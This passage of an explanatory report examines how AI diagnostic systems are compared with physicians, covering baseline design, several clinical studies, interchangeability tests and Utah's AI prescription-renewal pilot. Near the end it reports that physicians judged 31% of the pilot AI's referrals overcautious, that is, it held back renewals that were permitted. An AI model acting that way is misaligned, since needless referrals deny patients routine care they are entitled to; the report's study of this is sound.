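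The interface can matter more than time. V* is a set of questions about small details in large pictures. Its creators had reported a human accuracy of 99%, but Kang and colleagues' volunteers reached only 61% under the best conditions, even though the earlier test offered more possible answers, which should have made it harder. The volunteers probably did worse largely because they could not zoom in. A radiologist who had to judge a scan from a small picture in an online survey would have a similar handicap.

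People and the AI also have to choose from the same number of possible answers. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options on 192 questions, most of which had more than two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26. People choosing between two diagnoses would therefore have a large advantage, unrelated to skill, over an AI choosing among five.

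A written case can favour the AI even when the doctors get identical text. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that studies using written cases make doctors compete on the AI's terms, because another clinician has already examined the patient and written up the findings. It calls the studies' conclusions scientifically invalid. That criticism holds for a claim that the AI could replace a doctor in the examination room. But someone who types symptoms into a chatbot also gets advice based on text alone, so a fair baseline for that person is a doctor answering a written message. The test should then use the patient's own words rather than a clinician's summary.

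### Effort, help and incentives

People who don't try hard make an AI look better than it is. If 10% of participants click at random on two-option questions and the rest score 81%, the average falls to about 78%. Kang and colleagues guarded against this with eight attention checks, and excluded one participant from a follow-up study for clicking through. The risk is less obvious with experts, but a busy consultant doing a favour for a colleague may read a case less carefully than if a patient were waiting.

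McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. They want developers to state how much time the human participants had, how much they used, what resources they could consult and how they were motivated. In one of their invented examples, experts earn $200 an hour plus up to $200 for a high score. McCaslin and colleagues worry that a poorly motivated group will lead developers to overstate a model's danger. Comparing AI advice with such a group would lead people to trust the model too much.

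Participants should have the references they would have in the job that the AI might take over. Doctors at work can look up a drug dose or ask a colleague, so a test that forbids both may understate how well they do. Whether participants should be allowed to use AI is harder to decide. A baseline without AI shows what the AI adds for patients whose doctors don't use it. If most doctors in a clinic already use AI, the fair baseline for patients there is a doctor with AI.

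Graders who know which answers came from an AI may mark them more generously or more harshly. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians first graded answers from three AI models to their own clinical questions, knowing which model had written each. They then graded answers to different questions without knowing the source, and this time one of the answers was by a human researcher. Because the questions also changed, we cannot attribute a difference in marks between the stages to blinding alone. The human answers came from people trained to search the medical literature, so the baseline was a skilled researcher with time to read, not a doctor in a clinic. Graders may still recognise the source of an unlabelled answer from its length or style, and researchers can check for this by asking them to guess the source.

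Written tests also remove the incentives of real practice. A mechanic may diagnose a car honestly in a test, where he has no repair to sell, and still recommend an unnecessary battery at work. The Austrian computer repair shops charged more for the same fault when the customer mentioned insurance. A baseline without incentives shows whether the AI knows as much as the expert. To predict what advice customers will get, researchers need undercover visits to the experts. They should also test the AI as customers use it, including any advertising or sales links its owner has added.

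### What published baselines leave out

Many published baselines omit details readers need to judge them. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research on measurement and AI testing to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, then used it to review 115 human baselines. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that AI is "super-human".

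Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of AI on pictures. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Some of these baselines may have been careful, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell. Medical claims have similar gaps. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* finds that they often lack specificity, context and evidence.

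McCaslin and colleagues built several of Wei and colleagues' points into their reporting standard. Under that standard, developers should say who the "experts" were, how they found them, and whether they shortened the test to save people's time. They should also give a margin of error for the human results as well as the AI's. If the test was shortened, the simplest remedy is to score the AI on the same shorter set.

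### When a new baseline is not worth the cost

McCaslin and colleagues accept two kinds of reason for omitting a human baseline. It may be infeasible because of its cost, the law or safety risks, or uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or weaker AI models already score far above experts. Developers should then offer another comparison, such as a threshold that experts agreed on in advance. Comparing a model only with other models is riskier, since it can look unremarkable when all of them are improving.

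The number of experts needed also depends on the likely size of the gap between them and the AI. Only 2 of the 19 tax preparers whom GAO tested in 2014 calculated the right refund. If an AI got nearly all of the same returns right under the same conditions, researchers would hardly need more preparers to know which did better. But if the gap is 5 points and physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need more than 30 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more still once they allow for how the choice of cases affects scores. They should do this calculation before recruiting anyone, because a baseline of six physicians would probably miss a 5-point gap.

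## What do the recent comparisons of AI with physicians show?

AI systems now diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than general physicians, even when the physicians can look things up. When actors play the patients, reviewers also rate AI's treatment plans as appropriate more often than physicians' plans. But the size of AI's lead depends heavily on which physicians took part and what they could consult. Very experienced dermatologists still beat some AI systems at diagnosing skin diseases. When patients of a Boston clinic consulted an AI before their appointments, its diagnoses were about as good as the physicians', but its plans were less practical.

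### Hard cases from a medical journal

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, reports the widest gap between AI and physicians. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model invents a plausible result, because a missing result would reveal that the test wouldn't help. Another language model marks a diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

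Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading theory while another objects to expensive tests. Its most accurate version solved 85.5% of the 304 cases. Twenty-one American and British physicians, who worked only on the 56 most recent cases, solved 19.9%, and the best of them solved 41%. The smaller set doesn't explain the gap, because AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on all 304. Spending on tests doesn't explain it either, because a cheaper version of MAI-DxO solved 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 per case, while the physicians spent about $3,000 per case.

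The physicians had disadvantages. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. The researchers barred them from search engines, chatbots and other online sources, partly because the answers to the cases are published online. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 12 minutes on each.

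Nori and colleagues ask whether their system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital. The answer key is the published diagnosis, which the patients' own doctors had usually reached, so a hospital team with plenty of time would score far higher than a generalist working alone. A patient at a remote clinic has no such team, so the generalist is a fair comparison there. With either comparison, the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold, because none of the 304 patients was healthy.

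A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, measured how much the ban on references mattered. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists solved 22% of the cases without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO. On separate records from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from Microsoft's panel. The comparison still included no specialists or teams.

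Google had already measured how much worse physicians do when they can't look things up. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model*, had 20 physicians list up to ten possible diagnoses for cases from the same journal. Their lists included the right diagnosis about 34% of the time without help and 44% with a search engine. Google's medical AI, AMIE, scored 59%.

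### Six experiments with one model

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's 2024 o1 series with physicians in six experiments. Most of the human scores came from earlier studies. The largest group was the 553 practitioners whom Morgan and colleagues had asked to estimate the probability of disease. The model was modestly better than its predecessor GPT-4 at that task, and its estimates varied much less than the practitioners', which is to be expected when one model is compared with hundreds of people.

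The table shows three other experiments. The percentages are median scores per case, and "perfect scores" is the number of answers that earned full marks for setting out clinical reasoning.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing a patient | 6 | 97% | 74% |
| Setting out the reasoning, perfect scores | 20 | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 senior, 16 of 72 in training |

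The closed-book objection doesn't apply to the first two rows, because those physicians could use their usual references. The small number of cases is a bigger problem. After allowing for differences between cases and physicians, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the model's lead in diagnosis at 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41. Its lead in management was 48 points, with an interval of 38 to 59, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Most of the management lead is recent, since GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same five cases, not far above the physicians.

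The third row is weaker evidence about the quality of advice, because the scale measures how fully someone documents their reasoning. A physician with other patients waiting might reason just as well as a language model but write only two lines, while the model has time to write at length.

The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of 143 hard cases from the journal, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On 101 of those cases, it beat physicians from an earlier study. However, it received each case as a finished summary, whereas the physicians and AI in Microsoft's study had to ask for every fact.

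### Emergency patients and the purpose of triage

In the experiment closest to ordinary practice, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two senior physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians marked the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close. The patient counts are calculated from the published percentages.

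| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% (51 patients) | 55% (42) | 50% (38) |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72% (55) | 62% (47) | 53% (40) |
| Admission to hospital | 82% (62) | 79% (60) | 70% (53) |

The model led at every stage, and its lead was statistically significant at the first two. Biased marking is unlikely to explain this, because when the markers were asked to guess the source of each list, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The markers gave the same score only 54% of the time, but that kind of disagreement adds noise without favouring either side.

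Two physicians are a very small baseline, though. At admission, the first physician was only 2 patients behind the model but 7 ahead of the other physician. Both specialised in internal medicine, so the results don't show how the model would compare with doctors who work in emergency departments every day. The model and both physicians also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks.

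A more basic objection is that triage is meant to decide who can't wait, not to produce a diagnosis. That means thinking of the dangerous conditions and ruling them out. An adviser who always blamed chest pain on something harmless would usually be right, but would send home every patient with a heart attack. Brodeur and colleagues accept the point and call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often about how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what treatment they need immediately.

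The researchers separately tested for dangerous conditions, using teaching cases that each had a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses. From the information available at triage, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly higher than the share named by senior physicians, physicians in training or GPT-4. With only 16 to 18 answers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The model's lead on the most likely diagnosis is therefore much better established than any lead on the cannot-miss diagnoses, which matter most at triage. A larger test would also need to count false alarms.

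### How referees changed a comparison

Another emergency study, *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), describes MIRA, an AI agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and arranges admission. The cases came from the records of real patients at an American hospital. *Nature* published the referees' reports on the study, along with the researchers' replies.

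In the first draft, the researchers claimed that the AI had significantly outperformed six physicians. Four of the six were residents, meaning doctors still training in a specialty, and none was certified in emergency medicine. Referees said that such a group couldn't support a claim about physicians in general. The researchers replied that Germany, where they had recruited the group, has no certification in emergency medicine, and that residents provide most of the daily care in its emergency departments. The six may have reasonably represented the doctors a German emergency patient would see, but comparing AI with them was a weak test of whether it can outperform an experienced specialist.

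Ferber and colleagues toned down their claims and recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that in the final results on 311 cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, the four specialists 78.1% and the original six 71.1%. Using the stronger comparison group cut MIRA's lead from about 17 points to 10.

Four specialists are still a very small sample. If the accuracy of such specialists has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four chosen at random will differ from the true average by more than 5 points about a third of the time, so another four might have come much closer to the AI.

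The referees found a larger distortion in the scoring of prescriptions. The AI correctly listed 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking, compared with 5.1% for the physicians. But some physicians wrote the equivalent of "continue home meds", a normal shorthand in emergency departments, and received no credit for it. After the researchers counted this shorthand as a match, the board-certified physicians' decisions differed from the hospital's records only 11.5% of the time. Nearly all of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the scoring rule.

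Some problems remained after the revisions. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests in the patients' records, while the physicians ordered roughly 28 to 35%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that the extra information could explain MIRA's higher accuracy. Xing adds that most of MIRA's lead came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis, and that the gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections. However, the extra orders were only for blood tests, which do less harm than unnecessary scans.

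The simulation also suited an AI better than a person, as one referee complained. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), participants chose from more than 85,000 actions in the record system. The simulated patients answered from tidy summaries that doctors had written after the event, and the researchers excluded patients with unclear diagnoses. The records are publicly available, so OpenAI's models may have been trained on them.

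### Actors and real patients

Google has tested AMIE mostly on actors who describe invented illnesses by text chat. In one such study from 2025, AMIE's first diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. In a 2026 study that added skin photographs, heart recordings and medical documents, AMIE's first three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for 19 physicians.

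Liévin and colleagues extended this in 2026 to treatment over several visits, with 100 scenarios and 21 primary care physicians. At the first visit, specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%. The study measured plans against British medical guidelines, which one part of AMIE consults. The physicians also had to type to their patients, which few of them normally do. The Decoder quotes Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh as saying that many of the reported advantages came from how precise and complete the plans were, rather than from clear differences in clinical correctness.

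AMIE's specialised design may no longer matter much. When Google's researchers moved it from Gemini 1.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage over the plain model almost disappeared. General models such as GPT-5 also scored about as well as AMIE on a test of drug knowledge. The results may therefore apply to people who consult an ordinary chatbot, although the chatbot would have to ask the right questions without AMIE's prompting.

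The result was much closer with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it among its first three suggestions in 75%.

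Evaluators then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

These clinicians had several advantages over the physicians in other studies. They were not an unaided baseline, because they received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, including its list of possible diagnoses. They met the patient, in person or by video or phone, while AMIE had only the chat. They also contributed to the final diagnosis in the record. An AI that only matches clinicians under those conditions may well diagnose better than they do when both have the same information.

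The study also made things easier for AMIE by excluding emergencies, mental health problems, known pregnancies and patients with more than one main complaint, and by requiring everyone to use a computer instead of a phone. AMIE's plans were still weaker, perhaps because it knew less than the clinicians about what their clinic could arrange and what each patient would put up with.

### Skin lesions and 652 physicians

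*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) included the largest group of physicians. It compared 652 physicians with an older image-recognition network and two versions of PanDerm, a newer AI trained on skin images. The study drew on 1,117 cases that deliberately included rare and atypical skin lesions. The physicians completed 1,092 tests of 100 cases each, choosing among nine kinds of diagnosis.

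| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, magnified image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under a year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older network | 56.7% |

The same AI is 13 points better than a beginner and 2 points worse than an expert. With so many readers, the experts' small lead is statistically significant, but it matters to a patient only if they can see a dermatologist with more than ten years' experience.

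The physicians also had the ordinary photographs and the patient's history. When PanDerm was given these too, its accuracy fell to roughly that of the average physician. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the researchers partly attribute this to differences between the test photographs and those in the AI's training data. An AI that becomes less accurate when given more information about the patient would be a risky adviser, because users can't tell which facts to leave out.

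AI did lead on the simpler task of telling benign from malignant lesions. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 for the image-only version of the AI and 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgment. The AI correctly cleared 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly 3 in 10 malignant lesions.

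The most experienced dermatologists missed the fewest cancers. Dermatology Times reports that physicians overall were also more sensitive than the AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the physicians' average balanced accuracy of 0.65 and specificity of 65%, which imply a sensitivity of only 65%. Either way, the AI's threshold was probably too strict for a patient deciding whether to have a mole checked. Its high ROC curve suggests that, with a looser threshold, it could catch more cancers and still raise fewer false alarms than physicians do.

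Most of the readers were French, and most of the patients were of European descent, so the results may not hold for people with darker skin. PanDerm is a specialised image model from 2025, so the study doesn't show how the general chatbots of late 2026 would do.

### How much of the gap the comparator explains

Four of these studies each tested one AI against a weaker and a stronger group of physicians, or against physicians with and without references. The difference between the AI's two leads, given in percentage points, shows how much the choice of comparator matters.

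| AI system | Weaker comparator | AI's lead | Stronger comparator | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, 2026 | Generalists without references | 61 | Generalists with references | 47 |
| AMIE, 2025 | Physicians without help | 26 | Physicians with a search engine | 15 |
| MIRA, 2026 | Four residents and two specialists | 17 | Four specialists | 10 |
| PanDerm, image only | Under a year's experience | 13 | Over ten years' experience | −2 |

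The stronger comparator cut MAI-DxO's lead by about a quarter and AMIE's and MIRA's by about two-fifths, and it reversed the result in the skin study. AI therefore does lead the physicians tested on hard cases presented as text, and references alone don't close the gap. But nobody gave the journal cases to an even stronger comparator, such as a team of specialists with a library and several days, which might close much of the remaining 47 points.

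AI's lead over physicians was smallest in the comparisons that placed the fewest artificial restrictions on the physicians. This could be because artificial tests favor AI, but the systems and tasks also differed. MAI-DxO ran on much newer models than MIRA, and the cases used to test MAI-DxO were chosen to be too hard for a generalist.

### Physicians who use AI

In all but the Boston clinic study, the main comparators were physicians working without AI. Three randomised trials, two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues, show what happens when physicians get AI help. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* sets out the results:

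| Trial | Physicians | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing patients, 2025 | 92 | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Diagnosis of journal cases, 2025 | 20 | 44% | 52% | 59% |

The physicians without AI could use ordinary references or a search engine. Compared with them, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher in the 2024 trial, and GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher. The physicians with access would have done far better if they had copied its answers. They may have distrusted the AI when it disagreed with them, asked it the wrong questions or hardly used it. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

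These results weaken the assumption that a doctor with AI must be at least as good as the AI alone. They also show that comparing the AI with doctors who use AI, rather than with unaided doctors, doesn't always change the conclusion. That switch would cut the AI's lead from 18 points to 16 in the 2024 trial, and from 15 points to about 7 in the trial with journal cases.

A doctor with references but no AI is still a realistic comparator for patients whose doctors work that way. For patients whose doctors already consult a chatbot, the AI alone should be compared with a doctor who has the same model.

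No trial in the table makes that second comparison with a current model. Two used GPT-4 and the third used a version of Google's PaLM 2, both now obsolete. In Brodeur and colleagues' analysis of the five management cases, GPT-4 scored 42%, physicians who had its help scored 41%, and o1-preview scored 89%. A physician who followed o1-preview's advice could therefore have scored more than twice as high as one who followed GPT-4's, but a physician who ignored it would have gained nothing. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with a current model to find out whether physicians typically follow its advice or ignore it.

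## Is it enough for an AI to disagree with experts no more than they disagree with each other?

Most of the comparisons between AI and physicians scored both against a known diagnosis. Many questions have no known correct answer, or only one that other experts supplied. For these questions, researchers can instead test whether an AI disagrees with experts more than the experts disagree with each other. If it doesn't, the AI is interchangeable with them in the sense that replacing one expert with the AI makes a patient no more likely to get an answer that another expert would dispute.

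This standard is appealing mainly because people can apply it without settling who is right. Hospitals don't expect a new radiologist to agree with every colleague on every scan, and the standard doesn't require more of an AI. If two radiologists disagree with each other on 12% of scans, an AI that disagrees with radiologists on 10% seems less unreliable than it would without that comparison. The standard also allows more disagreement on hard cases, where experts are divided and no adviser can be expected to match them every time.

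### How the tests work

Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014) set out the interchangeability test in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, to decide whether a new kind of scan could replace an old one. To apply it to an AI adviser, researchers have the AI and several experts judge the same cases, and then calculate

D = (disagreement between the AI and an expert) − (disagreement between two experts)

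with each term averaged over all the pairs. Before the test, they choose a margin, which is the largest increase in disagreement they would accept. The AI passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for D lies below the margin.

Suppose two radiologists disagree on 20% of scans on average, while the AI and a radiologist disagree on 22%. The difference, D, is 2 percentage points. If its confidence interval runs from −1 to 5, the AI passes if the margin is set at 10 points and fails if it is set at 3. The choice of margin matters because 10 points would allow one extra disagreement for every ten scans.

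Radiologists have used the test on AI that produces images. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, Recht, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) had six radiologists look for knee injuries in 108 patients on both ordinary MRI images and images an AI had reconstructed from about half as much data. Swapping one kind of image for the other would have led to conflicting opinions no more than 4% of the time for any feature. Radiologists still read every image, so the study supports using the AI's images but doesn't show that an AI could replace radiologists.

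A non-inferiority test also uses a margin, but it compares accuracy, so it needs a reference standard. Suppose an AI is right on 84% of 1,000 cases and doctors are right on 85% of another 1,000. The AI is 1 point behind, with a confidence interval from about 4 points behind to 2 ahead. It is non-inferior if the margin is 5 points. With 100 cases on each side, the interval would run from about 11 points behind to 9 ahead, and the AI would fail the test.

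An AI doesn't pass this test just because a small study fails to find a difference. The study at the Boston clinic found no significant difference between the diagnoses of Google's AMIE and those of the clinicians, which is a weaker result than non-inferiority.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed another version, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of people. It needs at least three human judges and works as follows:

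1. Set aside one expert, and measure how closely that expert and the AI each match the remaining experts on every case.
2. Give a point to whichever is closer, or to both if they tie.
3. Count a win for the AI if its share of points is reliably higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat with each expert set aside in turn. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

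Suppose the AI and one doctor tie on 70 of 100 cases, the AI is closer on 12 and the doctor is closer on 18. Counting ties for both, the AI scores 82% and the doctor 88%. With an ε of 0.2 the AI wins comfortably, but with an ε of 0.1 the result is too uncertain to count as a win. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more. That makes sense for labelling data but would be a strange rule for medical advice, since an expert's high fee is no reason to accept worse advice from a substitute.

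### When agreement is a guide to accuracy

The interchangeability standard works very well when the doctors' and the AI's errors are all independent. Suppose doctors answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. Two doctors then agree on 68% of cases, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. An AI that is right 70% of the time would agree with a doctor on 62% of cases. Agreement would rise to 68% if the AI were 80% accurate, 74% at 90%, and 80% at 100%. The AI therefore disagrees with a doctor no more than another doctor would if and only if it is at least as accurate as the doctors.

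If doctors share errors, this test can fail an accurate AI and pass a less accurate one. Suppose all doctors give the same wrong answer on 10% of cases and the right answer on the rest. They never disagree with each other. A perfect AI disagrees with them on 10% of cases, so it fails unless the test allows its disagreement rate to be at least 10 percentage points higher than theirs. An AI that has learned to make the same errors passes because it always agrees with them.

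Real experts vary more than that, but they do share errors. Whenever two of GAO's tax preparers calculated the same refund for the waitress, that refund was wrong. Most practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey greatly overestimated the chance of cancer after an abnormal mammogram, so an AI that gave the correct figure would look like an outlier.

Bias causes the same problem when the answers are amounts. The five mechanics in the earlier example estimated 7, 11, 13, 15 and 19 hours for a repair that took 10. The squared gap between two of their estimates averages 40. An AI that correctly estimated 10 hours and an AI that estimated 16 would each have an average squared gap of 25 from the mechanics' estimates. Both AIs disagree with the mechanics less than the mechanics disagree with each other, but the first is exactly right and the second is 6 hours too high.

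### An AI that clears everyone

This test is also weak for rare diseases. At later screenings in the English mammography data, two readers disagreed about 2.8% of women. An AI that never recalled anyone would disagree with a reader only when the reader wanted a recall, which happened in 3.8% of readings, so D would be just 1 percentage point. This useless AI would pass with a margin of 2 points, because nearly all the women were healthy and everyone agreed about them.

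Overall agreement can also hide which patients an AI gets wrong. In the table, two AIs each judge 100 patients, 25 of whom have cancer. For simplicity, the doctors are right about all 100. The last column counts a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Agreement with doctors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with scattered errors | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 80% | 65 |
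| AI that misses cancers | 20 of 25 | 0 of 75 | 80% | 200 |

Defenders of the standard can reply that it needs a better measure of agreement. Weighting disagreements by severity would distinguish the two AIs, as would testing only patients with cancer. The AI that never recalls anyone would also fail this subgroup test. Among the English women with cancer whom at least one reader wanted to recall, the readers disagreed on 17% of cases, while that AI would disagree with a reader on 91%.

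These repairs are worth making, but they have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the weights, and people may reasonably disagree about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Subgroups are small, and with 25 cancers, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Researchers also need to know who had cancer, which they don't need to know to measure overall agreement. They could define the subgroup by the doctors' own opinions instead, but that would not help with cancers that every doctor missed, and no weighting of disagreements can reveal an error that the AI and all the doctors share.

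### Should an AI vary as much as people do?

The standard is most lenient where experts are least reliable. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, two pathologists agreed on only 25% of moderately abnormal moles, so an AI could disagree with a pathologist on 75% of them and pass. In Kahneman's audit, the premiums set by two underwriters typically differed by 55%, so an AI's premiums could differ from each underwriter's by the same amount and pass. Kahneman treated that variation as a costly defect, so it would be odd to make it the allowance for an AI that might replace the underwriters.

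There is still a case for letting AI advice vary as much as human advice does. A client whose quote already depends on which underwriter answers the phone is no worse off, in this respect, if an equally variable AI answers instead. Requiring the AI to be more consistent than people could delay a useful service over a standard that the existing service doesn't meet either. Some variation is also legitimate, as when two financial advisers recommend different but suitable portfolios.

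That argument supports using expert disagreement as an upper limit on how much an AI should disagree with experts, but an AI gains nothing by varying its advice as experts do. If 60% of experts would choose one treatment and 40% another, two experts agree 52% of the time. An AI that always chose the more popular treatment would agree with an expert 60% of the time. If it chose at random in the same proportions as the experts, its agreement would fall to 52%, and two identical patients could get different advice for no reason. Consistency is also risky when one system advises many people, because the system will repeat any error it makes.

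### Utah's prescription renewals

Regulators in Utah have relied on an AI's agreement with physicians to supervise how it renews prescriptions. State officials describe the programme as the first in the United States in which an AI can legally take part in such decisions, according to Medical Economics (2026). Doctronic, the company behind the AI, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025, and the service was running by January 2026.

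A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances.

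Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was its claim, reported in Nolan's *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (2026), that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, which Doctronic cites in its proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In that study, the AI's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%.

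Those two figures can both be right, because different diagnoses often call for the same treatment. Neither is much evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. Doctronic's proposal also doesn't give the rate at which two clinicians would have agreed on the same 500 patients, so the 99.2% figure can't show that the AI is interchangeable with a clinician, even for urgent care.

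The signed agreement has three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Some press accounts differ from the signed text. Nolan gives the first threshold as 250 renewals per category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases.

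The agreement's benchmarks include the "physician concordance rate", which is how often the AI and the reviewing physician agree, but the agreement sets no minimum for it. The agreement also doesn't require a margin or a measurement of how often physicians agree with each other, and an interchangeability test would need both.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%.

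The table converts these percentages into cases per 100 requests, counting "overcautious" as a vote to renew.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI referred to a physician | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests. The 91% figure excludes referrals, on which they agreed much less often. A system that always renewed would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time, so the AI's agreement rate was only about 11 points higher. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.61.

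The state also published a figure of 97%, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) correctly describes as the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians supported. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. Cases that the first physician had approved got no second review, so the second review could only raise the figure. The 91% is the better measure of agreement with a single physician.

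Fierce Healthcare also gives the 69% as a share of physicians, but the state's data sheet, which Marginal Revolution quotes, gives it as a share of reviews. The two shares could differ because one physician may have reviewed many cases.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were judging a product their employer's business depends on. They also saw the AI's recommendation and relied on the information it had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, both it and the physician might approve the renewal without knowing about that symptom, and their shared mistake would count as agreement.

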